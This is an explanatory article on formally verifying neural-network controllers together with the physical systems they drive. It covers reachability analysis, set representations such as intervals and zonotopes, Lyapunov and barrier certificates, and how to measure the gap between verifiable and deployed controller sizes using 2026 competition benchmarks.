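# Is the gap between verifiable and deployed neural controllers closing?

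## How a neural controller is verified together with the system it controls

A neural controller is a neural network that receives measurements of a physical system and outputs commands for it. Roboticists usually call it a policy. These networks now control drones, legged robots, fusion experiments and household robots. Engineers call the physical system the plant, and they use the same word for the equations that describe it.

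A neural controller learns its behaviour in training, from recorded examples or by trial and error in simulation, rather than being programmed line by line. An engineer cannot tell directly from the trained weights how it will act in a situation that training did not contain. Testing helps, but each test covers only one situation. Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every situation in a stated range. Verification programs can handle fairly small networks and fairly simple plants, while robots in use run much larger networks, and it is an open question whether this gap is shrinking. Measuring the gap requires knowing what a proof about a neural controller consists of and what determines how much computation it takes.

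### The closed loop and its specification

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the plant at a given moment, and its length is the state dimension. A pendulum needs two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity. A common quadrotor model needs twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The state changes according to a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) uses this form for the benchmarks of a yearly competition between verification tools.

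The controller acts at intervals, which are 0.1 seconds for the competition's quadrotor. At each sample, the network receives the plant's current state and computes a command, which stays constant until the next sample. The plant's new state then becomes the network's next input, so the controller and plant form a closed loop.

A proof about the loop has to fix an initial set, the states in which the plant may start. For the quadrotor, each position and velocity coordinate may start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The proof also has a horizon, the time over which the property should hold, which for the quadrotor is five seconds, or 50 control steps. The property itself is called the specification. Most work in this field uses reach-avoid specifications, which require the plant to reach a goal region and stay out of an unsafe one.

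The reachable set R_t contains every state the loop can be in at step t when it starts anywhere in the initial set. The avoid condition holds if R_t does not intersect the unsafe region at any step up to the horizon. Papers define the reach condition differently. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires every starting state to lead into the goal at some step, possibly a different step for each start. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) requires the whole reachable set to lie inside the goal at the final time, which is harder to satisfy.

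### Verified, falsified or unknown

A verification tool returns one of three answers. "Verified" means that it has proved the loop meets the specification from every state in the initial set. "Falsified" means that it has found at least one initial state from which the loop breaks the specification. "Unknown" means that it did neither. Verification is sound if a "verified" answer is always correct under the stated plant model for all the infinitely many states in the initial set, not just sampled ones.

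One trajectory that violates the specification is enough to prove that the controller fails it, but even a million good trajectories don't prove that the controller always meets it. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry still relies on sampling because it scales. Simulations also have numerical errors, so an apparent violation needs to be checked. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, starts with random simulations, and when one violates the specification, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting the loop as falsified.

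Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that an "unknown" result "carries no information", because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones on which the computed bounds were too loose. In the competition's spacecraft-docking benchmark, for example, simulated runs appear stable, but the set that CORA computes explodes over the 40-second horizon, so the tool's result remains unknown.

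### Why a proof about the network alone falls short

Much research verifies neural networks on their own, without a plant (the system being controlled). *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) calls this open-loop verification. It proves a property of a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, for instance that an image classifier tolerates a certain amount of noise. Open-loop tools handle far bigger networks than closed-loop tools do, partly because they can bound many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. One might try to verify the controller this way and then use the result in analyzing the plant.

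A plant with a single state variable shows what goes wrong. Let x' be the state one step later, and let

x' = 1.1x + 0.5u.

Without any command the state grows by a tenth at every step. The controller is a network with two neurons, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For positive x the first term is −x and the second is 0, and for negative x the values swap, so u = −x in both cases. The loop therefore reduces to x' = 0.6x. The state now shrinks at every step, and a start anywhere in [−1, 1] leads to [−0.6, 0.6]. A verifier cannot rely on this simplification, because a network with hundreds of neurons does not reduce to a simple formula.

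Suppose an open-loop tool has proved that for x in [−1, 1] the command lies in [−1, 1], and that no tighter range is possible. Putting this range into the plant equation gives a next state in [−1.1 − 0.5, 1.1 + 0.5] = [−1.6, 1.6], so the state might be growing. But reaching 1.6 would require the command +1 at the state +1, where the controller in fact outputs −1. Jafarpour and colleagues compare this procedure to treating the controller as an adversary, because it allows the worst command in every state and ignores that the controller pushes the plant back. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) explains that, for linear plants in general, bounding the plant term and the controller term separately and adding the two sets gives a valid but needlessly large result.

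The proof therefore has to cover the interaction between the network and the plant, which recurs at every control step. Over 50 steps, the calculation includes the network 50 times, each time with a different set of inputs that depends on all the earlier steps.

### Reachability analysis, step by step

The most common way to verify a neural controller together with its plant is reachability analysis. The tool starts from the set of initial states, S_0. Given a set S_k that contains all states possible at step k, it bounds the commands the network can output for those states. It then applies the plant equations to the states and their commands over one control period to obtain S_{k+1}. If the plant runs in continuous time, the tool must also enclose all states the plant can reach between samples. After each step, it checks the result against the unsafe region and the goal, then repeats until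 the time horizon.

S_k is an over-approximation of the true reachable set R_k. It is guaranteed to contain R_k and is usually larger, because computing R_k exactly generally takes too much computation. Soundness follows by induction, as Xie and Alanwar show. The two sets are equal at the start. If S_k contains R_k, then the states reachable in one step from S_k include all of R_{k+1}, and S_{k+1} contains those states by construction. If S_k does not overlap the unsafe region, then R_k does not either. If S_k does overlap it, the overlap may consist entirely of states the loop can never reach.

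The computation can also run in reverse, from the unsafe region back towards the start. If there are disturbances, it has to distinguish states that may end up in a region from states that must end up there. Akinwande and colleagues compute the states that may reach the unsafe region and those that must reach the goal, and combine these backward sets with forward ones. Backward analysis has received much less attention than forward analysis because it requires finding which inputs of a network could have produced a given set of outputs.

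All of these proofs are about the equations used to model the system. Xie and Alanwar, for example, verify a discretised version of the plant, in which a standard numerical formula advances the state one step at a time. Extending their result to the continuous plant requires a bound on the formula's error at each step and another bound for the times between steps. In the 2026 competition, the tool immrax supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its developers don't model how the command is held between samples. Their results therefore apply to a slightly different closed loop from the one other participants verify under the same benchmark name.

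### What each description of a set keeps and loses

A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of states, so each tool represents sets using a particular family of shapes. The choice of family largely determines how loose the result is.

The shape that takes the least computation is a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Interval arithmetic moves boxes quickly through sums, products and activation functions, but it loses every relation between the quantities involved. The resulting bounds can depend on how a formula is written. Jafarpour and colleagues give the example of a function containing (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables range from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic places this term in [0, 4] as written, but in [−2, 4] when it is expanded to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², even though a square is never negative. Xie and Alanwar ran plain interval arithmetic on six safety problems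 built on four small plants. The result was "unknown" for all six, although all were safe in 50,000 simulated trajectories.

Linear bound propagation keeps more. Instead of two numbers it computes two linear functions of the state, one that stays below the network's output over the whole set and one that stays above it. The bounds are exact wherever the network is itself linear, and each activation function gets a pair of straight lines that enclose it. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, 1], the formula that Kochdumper and colleagues give yields a line of slope 1/2:

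ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4, with an error of at most 1/4.

The same holds for ReLU(−x), with −x in place of x. Subtracting the expression for ReLU(x) from the one for ReLU(−x) gives u = −x with an error of at most 1/2. In the plant equation, 1.1x and 0.5 times −x combine to 0.6x before any number is substituted for x, and the remaining error is at most 1/4. The next set is [−0.85, 0.85], which is larger than the true set but still shows that the state shrinks, which the separate intervals could not.

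The value 0.85 comes from giving both enclosing lines the same slope. The lower line under a ReLU may have any slope α between 0 and 1, and for this loop, with the upper line unchanged, the bound on the next state is 1.1 − 0.5α. A flat lower line gives 1.1, a slope of 1/2 gives 0.85 again, and a slope of 1 gives exactly 0.6. Because the bound depends on these slopes, modern verifiers adjust them by gradient methods. In a deeper network, the best slopes for successive neurons depend on each other, and the resulting bound is unlikely to be exact.

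A zonotope applies the same idea to sets of states. It is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Several coordinates can share a factor, so the set can preserve relations between them from step to step, such as one being low whenever another is high. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) bases its whole method on preserving such dependencies between plant and controller at each time instant. However, zonotopes are always convex and symmetric about their centre, while a neural network's output set is often bent. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, in which factors can be multiplied together and the set can curve.

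The representation of the reachable set grows too, because each neuron whose activation must be approximated adds its own error term. In one of Xie and Alanwar's experiments, a layer of 200 neurons added about 200 generators. Tools merge generators to limit the representation's size, but this again loses some of the information it holds.

Taylor models express the state at each step as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. They capture curved dependence on the starting state well when the set of starting states is small. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in standard Taylor models. They cannot handle activation functions that lack a derivative at some point, such as ReLU at zero, and the error interval grows very quickly as the model passes through the network. The POLAR tool uses a different kind of polynomial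 for the activation functions and keeps part of the error in symbolic form so that less of it accumulates.

Taylor-based methods can also fail on wide sets, because a Taylor series converges only within a certain distance of the point it is expanded around. For the sigmoid, a common smooth activation function, that distance is π when the series is expanded around zero. Xie and Alanwar prove that raising the polynomial's degree cannot extend a Taylor enclosure past the corresponding limit. On an oscillator with two state variables and no neural network, their Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17 of 100, while a version that fits its polynomial to the whole set at once finished all 100 steps.

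An exact method can analyze ReLU networks without approximation. Each ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the method splits the set at every neuron whose input could fall on either side of zero. Kochdumper and colleagues note that v neurons can produce 2^v convex pieces. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) combines the pieces into a single object with four continuous generators, one binary variable and three constraints per neuron. This object stays compact, but answering a question about it may still involve searching through combinations of the binary variables' values.

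### How errors grow, and what splitting costs

Errors compound because each step starts from the loose set computed in the previous step, not from the true set. In the one-dimensional example, plain interval arithmetic turns [−r, r] into [−1.6r, 1.6r] for any r, so five steps multiply the width by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5. The true set shrinks to 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, of its original width. After five steps the computed set is about 135 times too wide, and it keeps growing with each further step.

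With more than one state variable, boxes add an error of their own. If the plant rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight such steps, each starting from the previous box, the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, attribute much of the looseness of early closed-loop tools to this effect and to the crude shape of boxes.

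The standard remedy is to cut the set into pieces and treat each piece separately. Cut [−1, 1] into ten equal intervals and look at the last one, [0.8, 1]. There the command lies between −1 and −0.8, so the next state is at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. By symmetry the ten results together fill [−0.7, 0.7]. With k pieces the bound is 0.6 + 1/k, which approaches the truth as k grows. How long the benefit lasts depends on when one cuts:

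| Method | Largest possible \|x\| after one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Linear bounds with equal slopes | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Intervals, ten new pieces at every step | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Intervals, ten pieces cut once at the start | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Plain intervals | 1.6 | 10.5 |

Splitting only the initial set makes each piece ten times narrower, but each piece still widens by a factor of 1.6 per step. Ending within 0.1 of the truth takes 105 pieces for five steps and about 1,100 for ten. When a method's error grows at each step, the number of pieces needed therefore grows much faster than the horizon.

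Where the range is split also matters. Splitting [−1, 1] at zero makes linear bounds exact, because each ReLU is a single straight line on either half, but intervals on the same halves still give 1.1. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as CLIPPER, built by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, exploit this by choosing which neurons or regions to split. How the controller was trained can matter more than which tool verifies it. In the competition's navigation task, CORA needed repeated splitting and 412 seconds for a conventionally trained network, but only 2.3 seconds for a network of the same size trained on sets of states to make it robust.

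The number of boxes that splitting produces grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Cutting each of n axes into ten pieces makes 10^n boxes, so a plant with four state variables needs 10,000 and a quadrotor with twelve would need a trillion. However, only axes along which the set has some width count. The competition's quadrotor starts with six of its twelve coordinates fixed at exactly zero, so cutting its initial set into ten pieces along each remaining axis would make a million boxes. State dimension alone can thus make a benchmark look harder than it is. Verification methods that lay a grid over the whole state space, such as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, face the exponential count even without a neural network.

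### Certificates

To prove properties of a closed loop without following its trajectories, one can look for a certificate, a function of the state whose value must change in a certain way at every step, and check that it does. F(x) denotes the state one step after x with the controller in place.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability. It is zero at the point where the plant should settle and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy the decrease condition

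V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the settling point.

V is like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V falls at every step, the state moves toward the bottom. If V falls only within some region, the proof covers only the starting states from which the decrease in V keeps the system inside that region. In the example, V(x) = x² works because V(0.6x) − V(x) = 0.36x² − x² = −0.64x², which is negative for every x except 0.

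A barrier function B proves safety. It must be at most zero on the whole initial set and positive on the whole unsafe region, and it must satisfy

B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

A loop that starts on the permitted side can then never cross to the other side. In the example, suppose states with |x| of 1.5 or more are unsafe, and let B(x) = |x| − 1. The condition then requires every step that starts in [−1, 1] to end in [−1, 1]. The linear method proves this, because it bounds |x| after one step by 0.85. Plain intervals give a bound of 1.6, which is too large, but splitting [−1, 1] into three pieces reduces it to 0.93, which is enough. This one check covers every future step, whereas the reachable sets in the table cover five.

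The hard part is finding the function and then proving the condition over a whole region. Manganaris and colleagues rate certificates as the most scalable of the verification methods they survey, but also the most specialised, since they mainly cover stability and staying within bounds. The scalability rating calls for some caution. Researchers commonly train a second neural network to serve as V or B, using a finite number of sampled trajectories. This works for large plants and requires no plant model, but Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge that the function may violate its condition between the samples. A sound proof requires separately checking every state in the region against a model, and the work again grows with the number of boxes and neurons.

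### Two series that grow at different rates

Verifiers can handle larger loops each year because of better set descriptions, cleverer splitting and faster hardware. But in 2026 Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett judged that the best solvers still do not handle the network sizes and nonlinear plants of real autonomy applications. Manganaris and colleagues observe that many tools accept only feedforward networks of modest depth, in which data passes through the layers once. They add that robot policies increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise.

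Such statements describe the gap at one moment. Whether it is closing depends on how two quantities change over time, both expressed in the same stated measure of size. The first is the verified frontier, which is the size of the largest closed loop that anyone has soundly verified by a given date. The second is the size of deployed policies, which are neural controllers that have run on real hardware and not only in simulation. The gap ratio is the size of deployed policies divided by the verified frontier at the same date.

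The gap narrows only if the largest verified loops have a higher growth factor, the number by which size is multiplied in one year, than deployed policies. If verified loops doubled in size every year while deployed policies tripled, verification would set a new record each year, but the gap ratio would still grow by half annually.

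## Choosing measures of size that make the comparison fair

The gap ratio needs a measure of size that applies to both verified loops and deployed policies. There are several candidates, and they rank the same controllers differently. The table compares three controllers from the 2026 competition. Its notation gives the number of neurons in each layer, so 4-500-2 means four inputs, one hidden layer of 500 and two outputs. Parameters are the weights and biases that training adjusts.

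| | Unicycle | Quadrotor | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4-500-2 | 12-64-64-64-3 | 4-256-256-2 |
| Hidden neurons | 500 | 192 | 512 |
| Parameters | 3,502 | 9,347 | 67,586 |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| State dimension | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Control steps | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| CORA's result | verified in 8 s | verified in 33 s | unknown after 95 s |

The unicycle controller has 2.6 times as many hidden neurons as the quadrotor controller, but the quadrotor controller has 2.7 times as many parameters. The docking controller has the most of both. No tool in the competition fully verified the docking benchmark, although its plant has only four state variables and linear equations.

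### Neurons, parameters and depth

The neuron count is the number of nonlinear operations a verifier has to bound. It limits the number of linear pieces an exact method may have to handle, and in an approximate method each neuron can add an error term. But a ReLU needs approximation or splitting only if its input can be both positive and negative over the set being analyzed. Researchers call such a neuron unstable. The number of unstable neurons depends on the set as well as the network, so a wide network may have very few on a tiny set.

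When a controller uses several networks, which neurons to count is not always obvious. VerticalCAS, the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, has nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each, one for each piece of advice the pilot may have received last. Only one network runs at each step, so the controller's size could be either 100 or 900 neurons.

Published layer sizes can also conflict. Sasaki and colleagues give three hidden layers of 20 neurons each for two of the three controllers in TORA, a benchmark about a cart with a rotating weight. JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*, a page from the makers of an open-source verification tool, gives 100 neurons per layer for all three. With four inputs and one output, a network has 961 parameters at the smaller size and 20,801 at the larger. The same page gives the networks six inputs, although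 the plant has four state variables. It is safer to take sizes from the network file itself.

The parameter count follows from the layer sizes, since a fully connected layer with m inputs and n outputs has m × n weights and n biases. For the quadrotor controller, this gives 832 + 4,160 + 4,160 + 195 = 9,347. The unicycle controller has more neurons but fewer parameters because its one wide layer connects only to four inputs and two outputs. In the docking controller, the connection between the two hidden layers accounts for 97 percent of the parameters.

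The scripts that load the benchmark files confirm the table's layer sizes for the unicycle, which JuliaReach lists with 500 hidden neurons, and the quadrotor, which it lists with three layers of 64. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* lists hidden layers of 4, 256, 256 and 4 neurons because the docking file includes linear layers that process the trained network's inputs and outputs. With these layers, the stored controller has 68,130 parameters, less than one percent more than in the table.

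A verifier passes linear bounds through a layer by multiplying them by the layer's weights, so the amount of arithmetic grows roughly with the number of parameters. This multiplication is exact apart from rounding, and the looseness in the bounds comes from the activation functions. A parameter count can therefore exaggerate how much harder a wide network is to verify than a narrow one.

The choice between neurons and parameters also changes the measured growth rate. If a network with several hidden layers doubles in width each year, its neuron count doubles but its parameter count roughly quadruples. Measuring verified networks in neurons and deployed ones in parameters would therefore make the gap appear to widen even if both grew at the same rate.

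Parameter counts are easy to obtain, since developers of large policies often publish them and anyone can calculate them for a small verified network. Comparing them becomes less reliable when the architectures differ. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it performs far more operations than its parameter count suggests. A diffusion policy that removes noise in ten rounds runs its network ten times for every action it generates, and a proof would have to cover all ten runs.

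Depth, the number of hidden layers, matters because each layer starts from the bounds computed for the previous one, so errors can build up within a single control step as well as from one step to the next. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study how a network's curvature, the rate at which its slope can change, depends on depth. The paper's upper bound on curvature grows linearly with the number of layers for networks built so that no hidden layer can amplify the difference between two inputs. In tests on random networks with two to five layers of 16 neurons each, the bounds for ordinary networks grew much faster.

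Still, a deep controller can be easy to verify. The competition's adaptive cruise controller has five hidden layers of 20 neurons each but only 1,821 parameters, and JuliaReach verified its control loop in half a second. Counting linear layers also overstates depth. The docking file has four hidden layers, but only two contain a nonlinear function.

### Controller inputs and state dimension

The number of controller inputs measures how much information the network receives at each step. It is often easy to find for a deployed policy, but it can be larger or smaller than the number of state variables. In JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, the cruise controller has five inputs for a plant with six state variables, and two of those inputs, the set speed and the desired time gap, are constants. In the CartPole benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, the controller has five inputs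 for four state variables because the sine and cosine of the pole's angle replace the angle.

Cameras make the difference much larger. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs, even if a few state variables determine everything in it. A proof about a control loop with a camera also needs a model of how the state produces the image, and the input count does not measure how complicated that model is. But an input that never varies adds almost nothing to the work of the proof.

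The airplane benchmark's controller has the most inputs and outputs in the competition. JuliaReach lists 12 inputs, 6 outputs and hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 neurons. But this controller violates its specification, and JuliaReach took two seconds to find a trajectory that shows the violation. A series of verified controller sizes should exclude control loops shown to violate their specifications, because finding a counterexample takes much less work than proving that none exists.

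State dimension measures the plant rather than the network. Its effect on cost is clearest for certificates, because a verifier has to check a certificate's condition throughout a region. Wei and colleagues derive a limit on the number of boxes that their branch-and-bound method examines in the worst case. Suppose the region is a cube with n dimensions and sides of length s. Let K be a number such that the value being checked differs between any two states by at most K times their distance, and let δ be the required precision. If the method uses only K to bound that value, the limit is proportional to

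(√n · K · s / δ)^n.

With K · s / δ = 10, the expression equals 200 for two dimensions, 160,000 for four and about 3 × 10¹⁸ for twelve. The method usually does better than this because it discards a box as soon as the bounds prove that the condition holds there.

The exponent applies to K and s as well. Doubling either K or the width of the region multiplies the number of boxes by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. So certifying a large plant on a narrow region can take less work than certifying a small plant on a wide region.

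A better bounding method can change the formula. If the method uses only K, the distance from a box's centre to its corners can be at most about δ/K. If it also uses the slope at the centre and a limit H on the curvature, that distance can be about √(δ/H). With K = H = 1 and δ = 0.01, the boxes can be ten times as wide, which reduces their number by a factor of 10,000 in four dimensions. This is one reason the verified frontier can advance without faster hardware.

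In reachability analysis, state dimension is a weaker guide. One of the quadrotor's twelve state variables, the yaw rate, stays at zero throughout. It starts at zero, and its derivative is zero because the benchmark sets the yaw torque to zero and gives the craft equal moments of inertia about its other two axes. In the cruise-control benchmark, three of the six state variables describe the car in front, which the controller cannot influence. The JuliaReach scripts declare 15 dimensions for the quadrotor because they store the three commands together with the state, so taking the state dimension from the scripts would overstate it.

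The attitude-control benchmark, which involves turning a rigid body, comes close to a controlled comparison with the quadrotor. According to JuliaReach's *Attitude Control*, its controller has the same three hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the system has half as many state variables. CORA took 5 seconds for attitude control and 33 for the quadrotor, while CROWN-Reach, another tool in the competition, took 3 seconds and 3,466. However, attitude control also has a shorter horizon, 30 steps against 50. Its initial set is 0.01 wide in each coordinate, while the quadrotor's is 0.8 wide in the six that vary, so the times do not show how much of the difference is due to dimension.

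Akinwande and colleagues compared CORA with their own tool, CLIPPER, and CORA failed on attitude control and the airplane. They attribute this to the amount of computation, which grows with state dimension and network size. Yet CORA verified attitude control in the competition with the same network and six state variables, so dimension and network size alone cannot explain its failure on that problem. The competition used a continuous plant, and CORA's developers tuned its settings, whereas Akinwande and colleagues advanced the plant in discrete steps.

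### Nonlinearity

Two control loops can match on every measure discussed so far and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The competition's navigation benchmark has two controllers, both 4-64-64-2, and CORA took far less time on the more robust one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the conventionally trained network but only 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach verified only the robust one. Robust training changed the function the network computes but not the network's size.

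The smallest possible K in the formula for boxes is the Lipschitz constant of the function being checked. For a network, this is the largest factor by which the distance between two inputs can grow on the way to the output. It might distinguish the two navigation controllers, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report it.

Lipschitz constants are easy to combine, but the result can mislead, as separate intervals can. In the one-dimensional example, the controller's constant is 1, and combining it with the plant's coefficients gives 1.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6, although the loop actually multiplies differences by 0.6.

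Curvature more closely measures what linear bounds fail to capture. It is zero for the linear docking plant and at most 0.1 for TORA, whose only nonlinear term is 0.1 sin(x₃). The quadrotor's equations contain the tangent of the pitch angle, which grows without limit as the pitch approaches 90 degrees, so a curvature figure for it is meaningless without a range of states.

The same measure can describe smooth activation functions. Wei and colleagues bound the second derivative at 0.77 for tanh and 0.097 for the sigmoid. A ReLU's curvature is zero everywhere except at its corner, where it is undefined, so the measure would miss the feature that makes ReLU networks nonlinear.

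The activation function that is easiest to verify differs between tools. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues proposed early benchmarks in *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that used only ReLU in the hidden layers, because the available methods handled it better. Two tools in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison accept only ReLU controllers, which excludes seven of the twelve test instances. But on TORA, JuliaReach took 66 seconds on the ReLU controller and had to split the initial set into 240 boxes. It verified the sigmoid controller and one that combines ReLU with tanh in about a tenth of a second each, without splitting. The ReLU task also has a wider initial set and twice as many control steps, so the activation function may not be the main cause of the difference.

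Contact and switching are harder to quantify. When a walking robot's foot meets the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and two nearly identical states can lead to different outcomes if the foot touches down in only one of them. A model with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. One could count the plant's modes and the possible switches before the horizon ends, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In VerticalCAS, the pilot can choose among up to three accelerations each second, which allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The organisers let tools assume a single choice per step, either the middle one or the worst.

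The evaluations discussed here don't use any of these quantities as a common scale. Akinwande and colleagues list the state dimension and horizon of each benchmark but give no figure for nonlinearity, and Sasaki and colleagues just give the plant equations. *Neural Network Control Systems*, the documentation of another verification tool, NNV, sorts plants into linear, nonlinear and hybrid, meaning that the equations switch between modes. TORA, which has one small sine term, is in the same nonlinear class as the quadrotor.

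### Horizon in control steps

The horizon in control steps shows how many times the network enters the calculation. Measuring the horizon in seconds can reverse the ranking. CartPole runs for 10 seconds and TORA's ReLU task runs for 20, but the CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the TORA controller acts once a second, so CartPole has 500 control steps and TORA has 20. The quadrotor and the unicycle have 50 each.

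If the computed sets stay equally complex, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. The errors can grow much faster. If a method makes the set one percent wider than necessary at each step and the loop does not shrink the excess, the set is about 1.6 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500.

CORA verified CartPole only after its developers reduced each radius of the initial set to 40 percent of its original size, which left 2.6 percent of the volume. The proof took 227 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the methods' bounds looser. The specification is also strict, so bounds that are tight enough for another benchmark can be too loose for this one. The cart's position and the pole's angle may start anywhere within 0.1 of zero, but both must stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10.

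More steps do not always mean a harder task. Halving the control period doubles the number of steps, but the plant moves less during each one. Under continuous feedback, which the tool immrax assumes, there are no control steps to count. Multiplying neurons by steps gives the number of neurons in the whole calculation and another ranking: 25,000 for the unicycle, 20,480 for docking and 9,600 for the quadrotor.

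Verification can be unsolvable even for small networks if the number of time steps is unlimited. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a plant controlled by a neural network ever reaches a target set, even for trivial plants and ReLU networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. If the number of steps is fixed and the plant is linear, one could in principle settle the question by splitting such a network into its linear pieces.

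Deployed policies run for much longer than most proofs cover. At CartPole's rate of 50 commands per second, an hour of operation is 180,000 control steps. A certificate that proves the state stays inside a safe region holds for any number of steps, so any comparison by steps should list it separately.

### The size of the initial set

The size of the initial set can matter more than every other measure. In 2026 JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only for starts within 0.004 of zero in six coordinates, instead of the benchmark's 0.4. Each side of that set is 100 times shorter, so its volume in the six coordinates is smaller by a factor of 100⁶ = 10¹². CORA proved the property for the full set, and so did CROWN-Reach after dividing it into 1,024 pieces. All three proofs are the same size when measured by neurons, parameters, state dimension or horizon.

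A smaller initial set makes verification easier because fewer ReLUs are unstable, smooth activation functions are closer to straight lines, and the plant equations vary less. With only a single starting state, the proof is one simulation with guaranteed error bounds, which a tool can often do for a network far larger than it can usually handle. A claim to have verified a large network therefore means little without the initial set used.

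The unicycle's controller, for example, has 500 hidden neurons, but the vehicle's starting position may vary by only 0.05 in each direction. The vehicle has to travel about 9.5 units along one axis and 4.5 along the other. JuliaReach still divided this small starting set into 21 boxes.

Volume is a poor basis for comparing different plants. It mixes units such as metres and radians, and it depends strongly on the number of coordinates. Cutting every side of a box to 40 percent of its length leaves 2.6 percent of the volume in four dimensions but 0.4 percent in six. Comparing the width along each coordinate with the machine's normal operating range is more informative. For a deployed robot, that range is usually wide and often unstated.

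The location of the initial set can matter as much as its size. The docking benchmark limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. At the worst corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the spacecraft starts within two percent of the limit. JuliaReach could not verify the full set. Its developers then halved the range of both velocity components, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, and the tool verified this smaller set in seven seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear specification, but the narrow margin at the start probably contributes too. The docking controller's 67,586 parameters count towards the verified frontier only if one accepts the proof for the smaller set.

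### A minimum record for each data point

No single number measures how hard a proof is, so each data point needs to include the conditions of its proof. A series of proofs can be used to estimate growth in one measure only if the other conditions stay the same or become harder. If the number of parameters doubles while the initial set shrinks by half in every direction, it is unclear whether verification has improved.

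The record should state how the tool treated the plant and the specification, since it may have simplified both. The unicycle benchmark includes a small bounded error in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, which covers fewer cases than an error that changes over time. In VerticalCAS, CORA verified two of the four initial climb rates when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but only one when the pilot chose the worst acceleration.

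How time is modeled can change whether a controller meets its specification. Three competition tools verified the single-pendulum benchmark with each command held constant for 0.05 seconds. In immrax's analysis, where the controller responds continuously, the pendulum missed its safe range from at least one starting state. Akinwande and colleagues found that the specification also fails when the plant advances in discrete steps. They found the same for two TORA specifications that competition tools had verified for the continuous plant.

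A result also needs a clear statement of what the tool guaranteed. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's attitude-control result as falsified in a table, but write in the text that the tool verified the benchmark. Even a sound proof depends on its assumptions about the plant. Wei and colleagues allow the real plant to differ from its model by a bounded amount. They note that their guarantee is only as strong as that bound, so if the bound holds with high probability, the guarantee does too.

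A computing time is useful only when reported with the hardware and tool version. JuliaReach's documentation lists 2.8 seconds for the reduced quadrotor proof, but the proof took about 10 seconds on the competition server. The table below lists the two quadrotor proofs by CORA and JuliaReach.

| Entry | CORA, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 12-64-64-64-3, sigmoid, 9,347 parameters | Same |
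| Plant | Quadrotor equations, 12 state variables, no disturbance | Same |
| Horizon | 50 control steps of 0.1 s | Same |
| Initial set | Six coordinates within 0.4 of zero, six fixed at zero | Six coordinates within 0.004 of zero, six fixed at zero |
| Specification | Altitude settles between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s | Altitude between 0.94 and 1.06, checked at the end of the 5 s |
| Time model | Continuous plant, command constant between samples | Same |
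| Kind of guarantee | Sound reachability proof for the stated equations | Same |
| Computing time | 33 s on the competition server | 10 s on the competition server |

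## Largest closed loops verified in the yearly competition, 2019 to 2026

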